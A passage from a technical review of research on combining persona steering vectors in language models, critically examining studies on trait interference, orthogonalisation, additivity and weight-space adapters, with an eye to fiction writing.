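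A judge model rates each preference from -2 (the text clearly contradicts it) to +2 (the text clearly shows it). Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided overlap and contradiction among each writer's four preferences as far as possible, so no set includes both emojis and a formal tone. They also avoided preferences that models satisfy by default.

Without steering, four models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, averaged -1.00 when the prompt omitted the preferences and 1.83 when it listed them. A prompt can therefore convey four preferences at once with almost no loss, although this average includes models much larger than the two that Subbiah and colleagues steered.

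Steering towards one preference at a time worked well for formal tone, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure, but badly for rhyme and screenplay format. For form, giving the model an example may work better than using a vector. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that showing a model samples of the person's writing worked best for strongly structural preferences, such as tweet style. Their method, which infers a written description of the person's preferences, did better on tone, such as sharp criticism.

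Subbiah and colleagues conclude that a vector transfers better from general questions to emails and summaries when the trait fits the new task naturally. That would explain why tweet style grew stronger when many other traits weakened, since tweets and summaries are both short. But the coefficients came from the general questions, and a coefficient that suits an answer about exercise may be too weak for an email. Subbiah and colleagues also acknowledge that performance depends heavily on both the task and the judge used for tuning. It therefore makes sense to retune a vector on story prompts before deciding that it doesn't transfer to stories.

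### Two preferences at a time

To compare ways of combining two vectors, Subbiah and colleagues went back to the general questions and the original judge, so problems of transfer didn't affect the comparison. Trait expression and coherence scores both run from 0 to 100, and the researchers consider text with a coherence score below 75 somewhat incoherent. The loss column compares each average with the score for the same traits steered alone, which was about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

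| Model | Method | First trait | Second trait | Average | Loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Orthogonalised | 45.2 | 48.3 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Separate layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
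| Llama | Orthogonalised | 63.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Separate layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The losses are probably somewhat larger than they look. Unsteered answers can score above zero on traits such as imagery, so part of each remaining score may not come from steering.

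On Llama, orthogonalised vectors give the strongest traits, while unit-length means give somewhat weaker traits but much more readable text. On Qwen, the unit-length mean at layer 20 scores higher than the orthogonalised vectors on both trait expression (56.4 against 46.8) and coherence (75.9 against 36.8). This is consistent with the orthogonalised vectors steering Qwen too strongly, since past a certain strength trait expression falls along with coherence.

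The unit-length mean also appears to steer less strongly than the other methods. Its coefficient is twice the average vector length, so with two vectors each trait is pushed by about one average vector length, equivalent to a coefficient of 1. The orthogonalised, separate-layer and tuned-mean methods use coefficients found by a search between 1 and 5, and only the tuned mean reduces them, for pairs that share a best layer. Much of the unit-length mean's advantage may therefore come from weaker steering rather than from equalising the vector lengths.

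Subbiah and colleagues suggest instead that vectors at different layers amplify each other, while a model can balance competing effects when the vectors enter at one layer. Distinguishing these explanations would require injecting the same two vectors with the same applied magnitudes, once at the same layer and once at different layers.

Equalising the lengths at least seems to do little harm. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the activation difference behind a vector and how well the vector steers, so a vector's length is not a reason to give its trait more weight.

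At layer 16, Qwen's text was almost fully coherent, but the traits kept less than half the strength they had when steered separately. This left room to raise the coefficient above 30, and a run at 40 or 50 might have scored higher than every row in the table.

### Does one preference win?

Subbiah and colleagues report that one trait often dominates the other, and that this happens more with unit-length vectors. Their averages support this on Qwen, where the gap between the two traits is 13.3 points for the unit-length mean at layer 20 and at most 4.4 for the three methods that use tuned coefficients. On Llama, however, the tuned mean has the largest gap, at 19.1 points.

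With orthogonalised vectors, Llama scores 63.9 on the first trait and 49.0 on the second, probably because the traits that happened to come first were easier to steer. Orthogonalising removes the overlap from only the second vector, but the second trait is still 13.2 points behind at layer 20 with a unit-length mean, which treats both vectors alike. Each score has a standard error of four to six points, so a gap of 13 could partly be chance.

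The averages can also hide cases where one trait dominates the other. If the first trait suppressed the second in half the pairs and the second suppressed the first in the other half, the two columns would match, even though a writer would lose one of the two traits in every pair.

### From two preferences to four

Subbiah and colleagues tested larger combinations on PLUME's emails and summaries. Trait scores fell with every method as they added vectors, and by four traits most methods scored zero or below on a scale from -2 to 2. Output from the unit-length means stayed readable and became more coherent, while output from the other methods gradually became incoherent. The unit-length mean at layer 20 gave the best balance on Qwen, and the tuned mean gave the best balance on Llama.

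Subbiah and colleagues describe these scores as negative or no trait expression, which is a little harsh. Zero is the middle of the scale, but in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' figures, a model that knows nothing of the preferences scores about -1 and a model with the full list scores 1.83. A steered text that scores zero is therefore about a third of the way from the first score to the second. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but four vectors that reach zero are probably still having some effect, though far less than a sentence in the prompt would.

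Part of the decline comes from the fixed coefficient. On Qwen at layer 20, the mean of the unit-length vectors had a coefficient of 58 however many traits were combined. The table below gives the total lengths that the dilution rule predicts if the vectors are unrelated. The last two columns show the effect of instead raising the coefficient to keep the total length at 41, its value for two traits.

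| Traits | Push towards each, coefficient 58 | Total length | Coefficient for a total of 41 | Push towards each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 41 | 58 | 29 |
| 3 | 19 | 33 | 71 | 24 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 29 | 82 | 20.5 |

Vectors at that layer have an average length of about 29. With four traits, each therefore gets half that length, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.5, whereas the search for single traits started at 1. This setting should produce coherent text with weak traits.

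Going from two traits to four cuts the push on each by 14.5. Holding the total length at 41 would still cut it by 8.5, because four unrelated directions would share that length. The fixed coefficient accounts for the other 6, or about two fifths of the loss. These figures describe activations, and scores may not change in proportion. A total length of 41 also left Qwen only just coherent on general questions, and emails may lose coherence more easily.

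The orthogonalised and separate-layer methods instead add every vector at its own tuned coefficient, minus any overlap, so nothing is averaged away. Four unrelated vectors of equal length make a composite twice as long as any one of them. Expression fell with these methods too, along with coherence, so a low coefficient can't be the reason. The vectors may have conflicted, or their total may have been too long. Conflicting meanings seem less likely, because PLUME's sets avoid contradictory preferences.

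Subbiah and colleagues point out that choosing coefficients for four vectors at once is a hard optimisation problem, and they had limited computing time. But it would have helped to use a simpler search that shrinks all the tuned coefficients by the same factor, because then only that factor has to be found.

### Natural and steerable traits

Zeng and colleagues asked instead whether the model's ordinary behaviour determines which traits can appear together in one generation. They compiled 53 traits suited to therapists, primary-school teachers, software agents and general conversation, and extracted vectors for Qwen3-8B and for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each trait, they tried several layers and coefficients up to 2.5. gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, scoring trait expression from 0 to 100.

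A trait counts as natural if the model already expresses it without steering, with a score of 70 as the main cutoff. A trait is steerable if its score has room to rise and steering raises it by at least 10 points on average. A few traits are intractable, meaning that the standard procedure can't extract a usable vector for them, usually because the model refuses to play the part. Moving the cutoff of 70 up or down by five points changed no labels. Varying the minimum gain from 5 to 15 points changed as many as ten labels in each model.

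The natural label is less straightforward than it sounds. Four of the traits labelled natural in Qwen3-8B had scored below 70, and apparently received the label because steering raised their scores so little. In gpt-oss-20b, humour is labelled natural even though steering towards it lowered its score by an average of 27.4 points.

The questions may explain some of this. Zeng and colleagues give "Tell me a joke" as their example for humour, and almost any model will reply with a joke. The same model might show no humour when asked for a ghost story. Whether a trait is natural for a model therefore depends on the questions, and a writer would need to check it again on the kind of story they want.

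### What happened to the 171 pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested pairs of the 19 general traits, which include humour, sarcasm, sombreness, hyperbole, anger and the Big Five. They steered Qwen3-8B at layer 20, using the maximum coefficient for every pair. A pair is constructive if both traits stay high, dominant if one stays high while the other is suppressed, and destructive if both fall below their levels when steered alone.

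The last column gives the average trait score across both members of the pair.

| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 85.8 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 35.5 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 43.1 |

All 40 destructive pairs join two steerable traits. Pairs of steerable traits matter most to a writer, who has little reason to steer towards something the model does anyway. Both traits survived in 29 per cent of these pairs, one in 38 per cent, and neither in 33 per cent. Even the constructive pairs, including those with natural traits, averaged only 53 per trait, so two traits can both count as surviving and still be fairly mild.

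Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors, because no pair that contains one is destructive and the natural trait is the one that survives in the dominant pairs. The counts show little benefit for the other trait, however. Steerable traits survived in 26 of their 48 pairings with a natural trait, or 54 per cent. In the 120 pairs made up of two steerable traits, 115 of the 240 traits survived, or 48 per cent. Sarcasm may therefore be hardly more likely to survive when paired with something the model does by default than when paired with another steerable trait.

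The definition of a destructive pair also favours natural traits, because both traits' scores must fall for a pair to count. A trait that scores 80 or 90 without steering may stay high even when its own vector contributes nothing. One could test this by adding only the steerable trait's vector and checking whether the natural trait scores as high as it does when both vectors are added.

The 19 traits also included only three natural ones, since natural traits formed just three pairs with each other. Judging by the published examples, these were agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquacity. The lack of destructive outcomes among the 51 pairs that include a natural trait may be due more to the mildness of those three than to natural traits in general. Zeng and colleagues also tested pairs only on Qwen3-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, seven of the general traits were steerable, which would make just 21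 pairs, and nobody knows how those would behave.

### Sarcastic villains and other collisions

Hyperbole is among the easiest traits to add alone. Steering raised its score by an average of 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b, the largest average gain in each model. Impoliteness came second in Qwen3-8B, with a gain of 40.8. Among the teaching traits, a creative and playful manner was steerable in both models, while patience, gentleness and respect were natural in both. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies exaggerated and undesirable styles. This may be more useful for fiction than for an assistant, since authors often want characters who overstate things or lose their temper.

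Zeng and colleagues name evil with sarcastic, evil with angry, and evil with sycophantic as destructive pairs. Anger, impoliteness and sarcasm also appear in many other destructive pairs. Loquacity and conscientiousness appear in many constructive ones, such as conscientious with agreeable, which would be useful for writing a helpful neighbour but less useful for writing drama.

Zeng and colleagues describe the failed pairs as aggressive or stylistically clashing. "Aggressive" is fair, but "stylistically clashing" is hard to accept for their examples, because nothing in the meaning of these traits prevents one speaker from having both. Sarcastic villains are common in fiction, and so are angry and flattering ones.

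Sarcastic speakers usually mean the opposite of what they say, so a judge could take a cruel remark as a joke and give it a low score for evil. But the text would still be sarcastic, so the pair would count as dominant, and the misreading would not explain a drop in both scores.

There is less evidence about pairs that contradict each other more directly. Zeng and colleagues chose the traits partly so that some pairs, such as sombre and humorous, would be likely to clash. They expected assertive and conscientious to combine cleanly. Neither pair is among the outcomes they name, so a writer who wants a funny funeral scene can't tell from the published examples whether the sombre and humorous vectors would work together.

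### Conflict or too strong a push?

The pair tests went beyond the range of the single-trait tests, in which Zeng and colleagues stopped at a coefficient of 2.5. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length, each with a coefficient of 2.5, make a composite about as long as one vector with a coefficient of 3.5. If a single trait would also have declined at 3.5, a destructive result could occur without any conflict between the vectors.

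*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives an extreme example of steering too strongly. With several traits combined at a coefficient of 2.5 in the paper's least restricted setting, coherence fell by 90 points and the output became a string of words such as "just", "it" and "right". The trait score also fell, but only by about 10 points. Broken text can therefore lower a trait score, although this case doesn't show that it can lower it by much.

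Coherence scores would help to show whether low trait scores among the 171 pairs come from a conflict between the traits or from the steering coefficient, but the summary results include only trait scores and cosines. If a sarcastic villain scored low on both traits in clear prose, that would suggest a conflict. Low scores in incoherent text would suggest that the coefficient was the cause.

If each steerable trait had an independent 48 per cent chance of surviving, about 60 of the 120 pairs would keep exactly one trait. Only 45 did, so the two traits survived together or failed together more often than chance would suggest. This pattern fits a general breakdown of the text, which would suppress both traits, better than it fits competition between traits, which should leave more pairs with only one.

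This is suggestive at best. Each trait appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Related traits may also rise and fall together for other reasons, such as a judge looking for anger also noticing impoliteness. Zeng and colleagues have only one result per pair, with no repeated runs to show how much the labels would change by chance.

The length of the composites only weakly supports the same explanation. The vectors in destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, so if they were equally long, their sums had an effective coefficient of about 3.9, compared with 3.5 for dominant pairs. But the coefficient for constructive pairs was 3.8, close to that of destructive pairs, so length alone can't have decided the outcome.

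None of the 48 pairs with one natural trait was destructive, although they had the same coefficients as the pairs with two steerable traits. At the failure rate of those pairs, 16 would have been destructive. This is the best reason to think that the particular traits matter and not just the amount of steering. But the high starting scores of natural traits may account for the result, and their vectors may also be shorter, which would make the total steering weaker. A collapsed text might also keep a high score for loquacity, since repetition takes up a lot of words.

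Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with random vectors of equal length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did so for single vectors, comparing difference-of-means vectors with random ones of the same length at 109 settings. The difference-of-means vectors moved the model's behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, and the random ones by 0.001. Vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect. So a single vector's effect on its own trait comes from its direction, not just its length.

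This doesn't show how a second vector affects the first trait. To test that, one could keep the sarcasm vector at 2.5 and replace the evil vector with a random one, the control suggested earlier for BILLY. If sarcasm fell just as far, the extra perturbation would explain the pair's failure. If sarcasm stayed strong, that would mean evil and sarcasm conflict inside the model, however well they go together in a character.

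The random vector would have to be chosen with care, because it may disturb the text less than a persona vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* controls for this by scaling random vectors until they change the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors do, and the real vectors still steer far better.

A simpler test, which needs no random vectors, is to cut both coefficients from 2.5 to about 1.8, so that the sum of two unrelated vectors is about as long as one vector at 2.5. The test should compare each trait's score in the pair with its score alone at 1.8, because the smaller coefficient will itself lower expression. Any of the 40 destructive pairs that recovered would have been steered too strongly, and those that still failed would be worth examining for a conflict.

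## Are persona vectors independent enough to be added?

If evil and sarcasm conflict inside a model, their vectors might already show it. Even when two vectors are orthogonal, adding both may not give a text each trait at the strength it has alone. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that steering one trait changed others too, sometimes just as much, even after they had made the vectors exactly orthogonal. *PERSONA*, also from 2026, seems to disagree, presenting personality vectors as an algebra in which sums and differences have predictable effects.

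The studies mostly test different properties, so they disagree less than they appear to. A vector is selective if it changes only its own trait. Two vectors are additive if their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. A curiosity vector that also calms the narrator isn't selective, but its effects are still additive if it removes the same amount of anxiety whatever other vectors are added. A writer can then restore the lost anxiety by adding more of the anxiety vector.

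### How orthogonal are the vectors?

*PERSONA*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, splits each of the Big Five traits into two poles, such as outgoing and solitary. It extracts a vector for each of the ten poles from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and calls the vectors "approximately orthogonal". Opposite poles naturally have negative cosines, but some pairs from different traits overlap heavily as well:

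| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | -0.71 |

The paper discusses these pairs because they are unexpected, so they aren't typical. For example, the inventive vector has little overlap with nervous or careless. Still, a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of only 41 degrees, and removing that overlap would shorten one of the vectors by a third. "Approximately orthogonal" is therefore accurate for some of the pairs, but not for the set as a whole.

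*PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to stereotypes in the training data, where calm people are often dependable too. The extraction procedure may also contribute. Without steering, the model already scores 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, so answers prompted to lack either trait depart from its usual manner. The calm and dependable vectors may therefore both point partly back towards that manner. This would also explain why the nervous and careless vectors, which both point away from it, resemble each other.

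### Tests of scaling and addition

*PERSONA* tests its algebra with a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item rewritten as a situation for the model to respond to. GPT-4.1-mini rates the responses. Its ratings seem reliable for this purpose, since they had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts on 200 responses.

Scaling works well. For most vectors, the correlation between the coefficient and the questionnaire score was above 0.9. The main exception was the dependable vector, presumably because the model had little room to become more dependable.

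Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These results show that each trait moved in the right direction, but additivity also requires the sizes of the effects to add up. The best evidence for that comes from a test of the inventive and nervous vectors, scored from 0 to 100 for trait expression:

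| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The interaction is only -0.3 for inventive and -0.6 for nervous. The unwanted effect on carelessness is 11.2, exactly the sum of the separate effects. The effects add almost perfectly here, but this is one pair at one strength, and it was an easy case because the two vectors barely overlap.

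A larger test held the outgoing vector's coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate vector's coefficient from -1 to 2. Extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4. *PERSONA* takes this as causal evidence that the two vectors are independent.

The single-trait scores suggest that persona vectors do not act independently when combined. Used alone at -1, the compassionate vector lowered the model's compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8. When the outgoing vector was also applied, the same subtraction left the score at 85.3. If the two tests used the same questions, as their matching baselines suggest, the outgoing vector offset about 13 points of the 19-point drop.

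This interaction would be hard to see at positive coefficients because compassion started at about 91 and had little room to rise. Addition failed in the only condition where compassion had plenty of room to change. That condition would also interest novelists most, since a charming character who cares about nobody is more useful in a plot than a charming, kind one.

### What the benchmark scores measure

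The main result of *PERSONA* is a score of 9.60 on PersonalityBench, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, which retrains some of the model's weights. PersonalityBench has about 90 questions for each Big Five trait. *PERSONA* steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards one pole of a trait at a time, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each trait's total is the sum of the scores for its two opposite poles, and 9.60 is the average of the five totals. For openness, the inventive vector scored 4.91 and the consistent vector 4.90, for a total of 9.81.

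No answer in this test involved more than one trait, so the score of 9.60 is a good result for single vectors but doesn't measure composition. A prompt containing a model-written description of the trait scored 9.43, so the vectors' advantage over careful prompting is small.

The win rates of up to 91 per cent do involve combined vectors, and come from PERSONA-EVOLVE, a benchmark that places each of 100 characters in eight situations. In one situation, a food truck owner with a growing queue has to answer an invitation while sounding overwhelmed. Before every reply, the system chooses a coefficient for each Big Five trait and adds the resulting vectors. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the steered reply won overall in 73.2 per cent of cases for Ministral-8B and 90.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

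Those replies were compared with unsteered ones, so a win doesn't show that several vectors did better than one, or that every trait in the sum appeared in the text. In the food truck example, the system made the reply sound more harried just by suppressing conscientiousness.

The judging procedure is a bigger problem because the published prompt labels one reply "Steered" and the other "Non-steered", and places the steered one first. A judge could therefore favour the steered reply whatever its quality. On depth and relevance, where the steered replies had no obvious advantage, they won only 48.0 to 61.4 per cent of the time.

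### Removing the overlap left the side effects

Bhandari and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) used text labelled high or low on each Big Five trait to compute one direction per trait for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They then prepared six versions of each model's set of directions. The last column gives the largest overlap left between directions in Llama, ignoring sign.

| Version | What happens to the directions | Largest cosine left |
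|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | not listed |
| Whitened | All change together to reduce their correlations | 0 |
| One after another | Each loses its overlap with those already treated | 0 |
| Selective | Only overlaps above a cosine of 0.5 are removed | 0.47 |
| Half-strength | Half of each overlap above 0.5 is removed | 0.53 |
| Symmetric | All become orthogonal together, in no particular order | 0 |

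The half-strength version allows a rough estimate of the original overlap. If removing half of the overlap from a single pair left a cosine of 0.53, the cosine began at nearly 0.8. These directions therefore probably overlapped about as much as the most similar pairs in *PERSONA*, so the geometry in the two studies doesn't differ much.

Bhandari and colleagues then steered towards and away from one trait at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect on a trait is the difference in its rating between the two directions of steering, so the largest possible effect is 4. The table gives the results for Llama. "Side effect" means the largest change in any trait other than the one being steered.

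| Steered trait | Own change, original | Side effect, original | Own change, symmetric | Side effect, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | -3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | -3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | -2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | -3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | -2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | -3.1 (neuroticism) |
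| Neuroticism | 3.1 | -3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | -3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors orthogonal hardly helped. On average, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on Ministral. These reductions may not be real, because the fractions in the scores suggest that each figure is based on only eight to ten questions. Another reason for doubt is that whitening and the symmetric method removed the overlap equally well and kept the same share of the original directions, yet their scores on Ministral differ by up to 0.33.

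Averaging the four side effects is fairer than taking the largest, which chance will often inflate. With symmetric vectors on Llama, the other traits changed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the trait being steered. The selective version left cosines of up to 0.47, but its average side effect was also 2.2, and the remaining overlap made no visible difference to the text.

Two other conclusions in the paper are weaker. When Bhandari and colleagues removed overlaps between vectors one after another on Llama, steering towards conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and steering towards extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. They attribute this to the order of the subtractions, but subtracting an overlap can only shrink a vector, not reverse it, and one of their vectors kept -1.00 of its original signal, which is an exact reversal. The software probably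 flipped some signs, as standard routines for this calculation can do.

They also report that orthogonal vectors make the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when they steered towards the trait and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered away. But the higher figures come from an earlier paper, so a difference between the two sets of runs would also explain the drops. If removing the shared part of the vectors damaged the text, removing less of it should have caused less damage, yet the selective and half-strength versions scored about the same as the fully orthogonal one.

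Low fluency may also account for some of the side effects. A fluency score of 2.8 out of 5 suggests that some of the answers steered away from openness were hard to read, and a judge may rate a garbled answer as careless, cold and anxious. Each effect is the difference in scores between steering toward openness and steering away from it, so garbled answers in one direction would shift every trait. On Llama, the openness vector raised conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowered neuroticism, which fits this explanation. Bhandari and colleagues see the pattern as movement along "a broader social axis" in the model, which is also possible. Human ratings of the readable answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

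### How orthogonal vectors can have overlapping effects

If the model has a general direction for pleasantness, five persona vectors can all point partly along it even after they are orthogonalised against one another. For example, if the vectors have length 1 and the pleasantness direction is their sum divided by √5, each vector has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that direction and a cosine of 0 with each of the other four vectors. Steering towards any of the five then makes the text more pleasant, and a judge will raise several scores.

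More generally, the angle between two vectors compares the places where the code pushes the activations. An effect depends on how the rest of the model turns that push into text, and how a reader or judge responds to the text. For small pushes, one can write the change in the score for trait B as

change in B = *g* · *v*

where *v* is the added vector and *g* holds the sensitivity of B's score to each activation. The persona vector for B is a difference between two averages, and it need not point the same way as *g*.

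In a hypothetical example, the vectors for suspense and lyricism are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each unit along the first axis raises the suspense score by 25 points and the lyricism score by 15, because the judge rates slow, watchful sentences as lyrical. Each unit along the second axis raises the lyricism score by 20 points and leaves the suspense score unchanged. Adding the suspense vector therefore raises lyricism by 15 points, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

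Adding the vector (0.8, -0.6) raises suspense by 25 × 0.8 = 20 points and changes lyricism by 15 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.6 = 0. Its cosine with the lyricism vector is -0.6, so in this example the vectors can't be orthogonal if their effects are to be separate.

Some of the overlap comes from the traits themselves. A patient, reassuring reply is evidence of both agreeableness and emotional stability, and a sensible reader will notice both however the vectors are changed. As the effects compound during generation, both impressions grow stronger.

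*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes training each vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted, and reports that the resulting vectors are nearly orthogonal and control several traits more independently. But this training also fits each new vector to the model's behavior under the earlier ones. That could explain the greater independence, with the near-orthogonality only a by-product.

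### Adding weight updates instead of vectors

In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Luke Baines and colleagues combined traits by changing a model's weights. They trained a low-rank adapter, a compact set of weight changes, to amplify or suppress each Big Five trait, then scaled each adapter and added the changes together. They ran their fullest tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The adapters' effects on their target traits were nearly additive. When one adapter suppressed conscientiousness and another amplified extraversion, each of these traits scored nearly the same as with its own adapter alone. Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism also changed, but less predictably. When Baines and colleagues varied the scales of the openness and neuroticism amplifiers, the two traits changed fairly independently.

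This is better than most results with activation vectors, but addition in weight space may not be the reason. Each adapter was trained on instructions to show one trait and not to vary on the other four, so it was trained directly for selectivity, unlike vectors made by the usual subtraction of means. A persona vector trained with the same instructions might do as well.

The two kinds of addition are also more closely related than they sound. The simplest adapters, which still worked in these experiments, have rank one. They change a weight matrix by *ba*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are vectors. When the model applies the changed matrix to an input *x*, the result gains an extra term:

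*ba*ᵀ*x* = (*a* · *x*)*b*

The adapter therefore adds the fixed direction *b*, like a steering vector, but with a coefficient that depends on the input. The coefficient can be large at words where a trait is relevant and near zero at other words, and the adapter can do this at many places in the model.

Adapters also have a limit on total strength. When Baines and colleagues combined five of them, one for each trait, MMLU performance tended to hold up until the scales summed to about 2, an average of 0.4 each. Beyond that, it was much more likely to decline. A control adapter, trained not to change any trait, also altered the model's behaviour. If every adapter contains the same unintended change, a sum of five contains it five times.

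### Does a model add a persona to a task?

The studies so far add something to the model from outside. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether a model does something similar by itself when a prompt gives it a persona and a task. He compared the activations for four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both. If the model adds, then

effect of both = effect of persona + effect of task

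Xu tested three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for a haiku about Monday mornings by Yoda or Maya Angelou, while others described a doctor or a chef in several lines. With the longer descriptions, in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the sum of the persona and task effects had a cosine of 0.82 with their true joint effect at the end of the prompt. The two effects had a cosine of 0.17 with each other, so each added something different.

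He then replaced the real activation with the sum and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. With the shorter personas, the sum was an excellent substitute at layer 6, where the median divergence was 0.0004, but a poor one at layers 14 and 18, where the medians were 0.37 and 1.37.

The early figures are less impressive than they look because the persona's description was still in the prompt, so later layers could use it again to repair any damage. In another of Xu's tests, words associated with the persona appeared in 16 of 24 ordinary answers, in 14 when he substituted the sum, and in 15 when he subtracted the persona's effect at the same place. The count fell to one only when he deleted the description from the prompt.

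The same dependence on the prompt explains why the sum can't replace a long description. With the description removed, the median divergence from the original answers was 3.05. Inserting the sum reduced it only to 2.84, and inserting the exact activation from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64, so errors in the addition weren't the main obstacle. The model keeps attending to the words of the description as it generates each answer, and one altered activation can't replace all of them.

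Xu made his changes at the end of the prompt, whereas most persona steering acts on every token of the answer, so his result doesn't rule out replacing a description with persistent steering. It does fit the small changes that Frising and Balcells saw in longer answers. As evidence about composition, it covers only the start of an answer and only a persona combined with a task. The experiment didn't test whether two personas in one prompt would add as neatly.

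### How far does the cosine predict interference?

The cosine between two persona vectors is used to calculate the length of their sum, and it may also indicate whether steering towards one trait will raise or lower the other. In *PERSONA*, the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness raised carelessness.

The cosine is a much worse guide to the size of the effect. At a coefficient of 2, the nervous vector's projection on the careless direction is 2 × 0.60, or 1.2 times the nervous vector's own length. If the two vectors are about equally long, that is a bigger push along the careless direction than the careless vector gives at a coefficient of 1. Yet the nervous vector raised the carelessness score only to 18.2, while the careless vector raised it to 83.8. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, vectors with a cosine of zero had large effects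 on each other's traits. The cosine can therefore make interference look more or less serious than it is.

Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to how a pair of traits will combine. Zeng and colleagues found that its average was only slightly higher among pairs in which both traits failed than among pairs in which both survived. Xu also found a gap between geometry and behaviour, since the part of the activations that simple addition did not account for could be large without changing the output much.

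The two main studies don't conflict on whether trait vectors can be added, because Bhandari and colleagues never added two of them, but they differ on how much a vector affects traits other than its target. In the *PERSONA* test, the nervous vector's effect on carelessness was 18 per cent of its effect on nervousness, while the side effects Bhandari and colleagues measured averaged about 70 per cent of the intended effect.

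Much of that gap could come from the different baselines. In *PERSONA*, the inventive vector barely changed nervousness, from 13.0 to 12.8, but an unsteered assistant is rarely nervous and can't become much less so. Bhandari and colleagues compared steering towards openness with steering away from it, and steering away may have made the model anxious. Steering all ten of *PERSONA*'s vectors in both directions and scoring every trait each time would test this.

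Even if their effects add perfectly, persona vectors that also shift other traits can partly cancel each other. Suppose a story needs a curious, anxious narrator, and the symmetric vectors on Llama have additive effects. The openness vector raises openness by 2.9 and lowers neuroticism by 3.0, while the neuroticism vector raises neuroticism by 3.25 and lowers openness by 1.4. Adding both at full strength would raise openness by 1.5 but neuroticism by only 0.25, so the narrator would be fairly curious but hardly anxious.

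The writer can correct for the side effects by solving two equations for the vectors' strengths. Gaining one point on each trait requires 0.88 of the openness vector's tested strength and 1.12 of the neuroticism vector's. Without the side effects, 0.34 and 0.31 would be enough. The corrected composite is about three times as long, so it uses about three times as much of the steering possible before the model's prose becomes incoherent.

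## Can a better way of combining vectors remove the interference?

Correcting the coefficients kept both traits in the example of the curious, anxious narrator, but it made the composite vector three times as long. To avoid this, several recent methods change how, where or when the vectors act. Most of them beat plain addition in their own tests. But much of the gain seems to come from steering each trait better rather than from reducing interference between traits, and hardly any of the evidence comes from creative writing.

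### Rotating the activations

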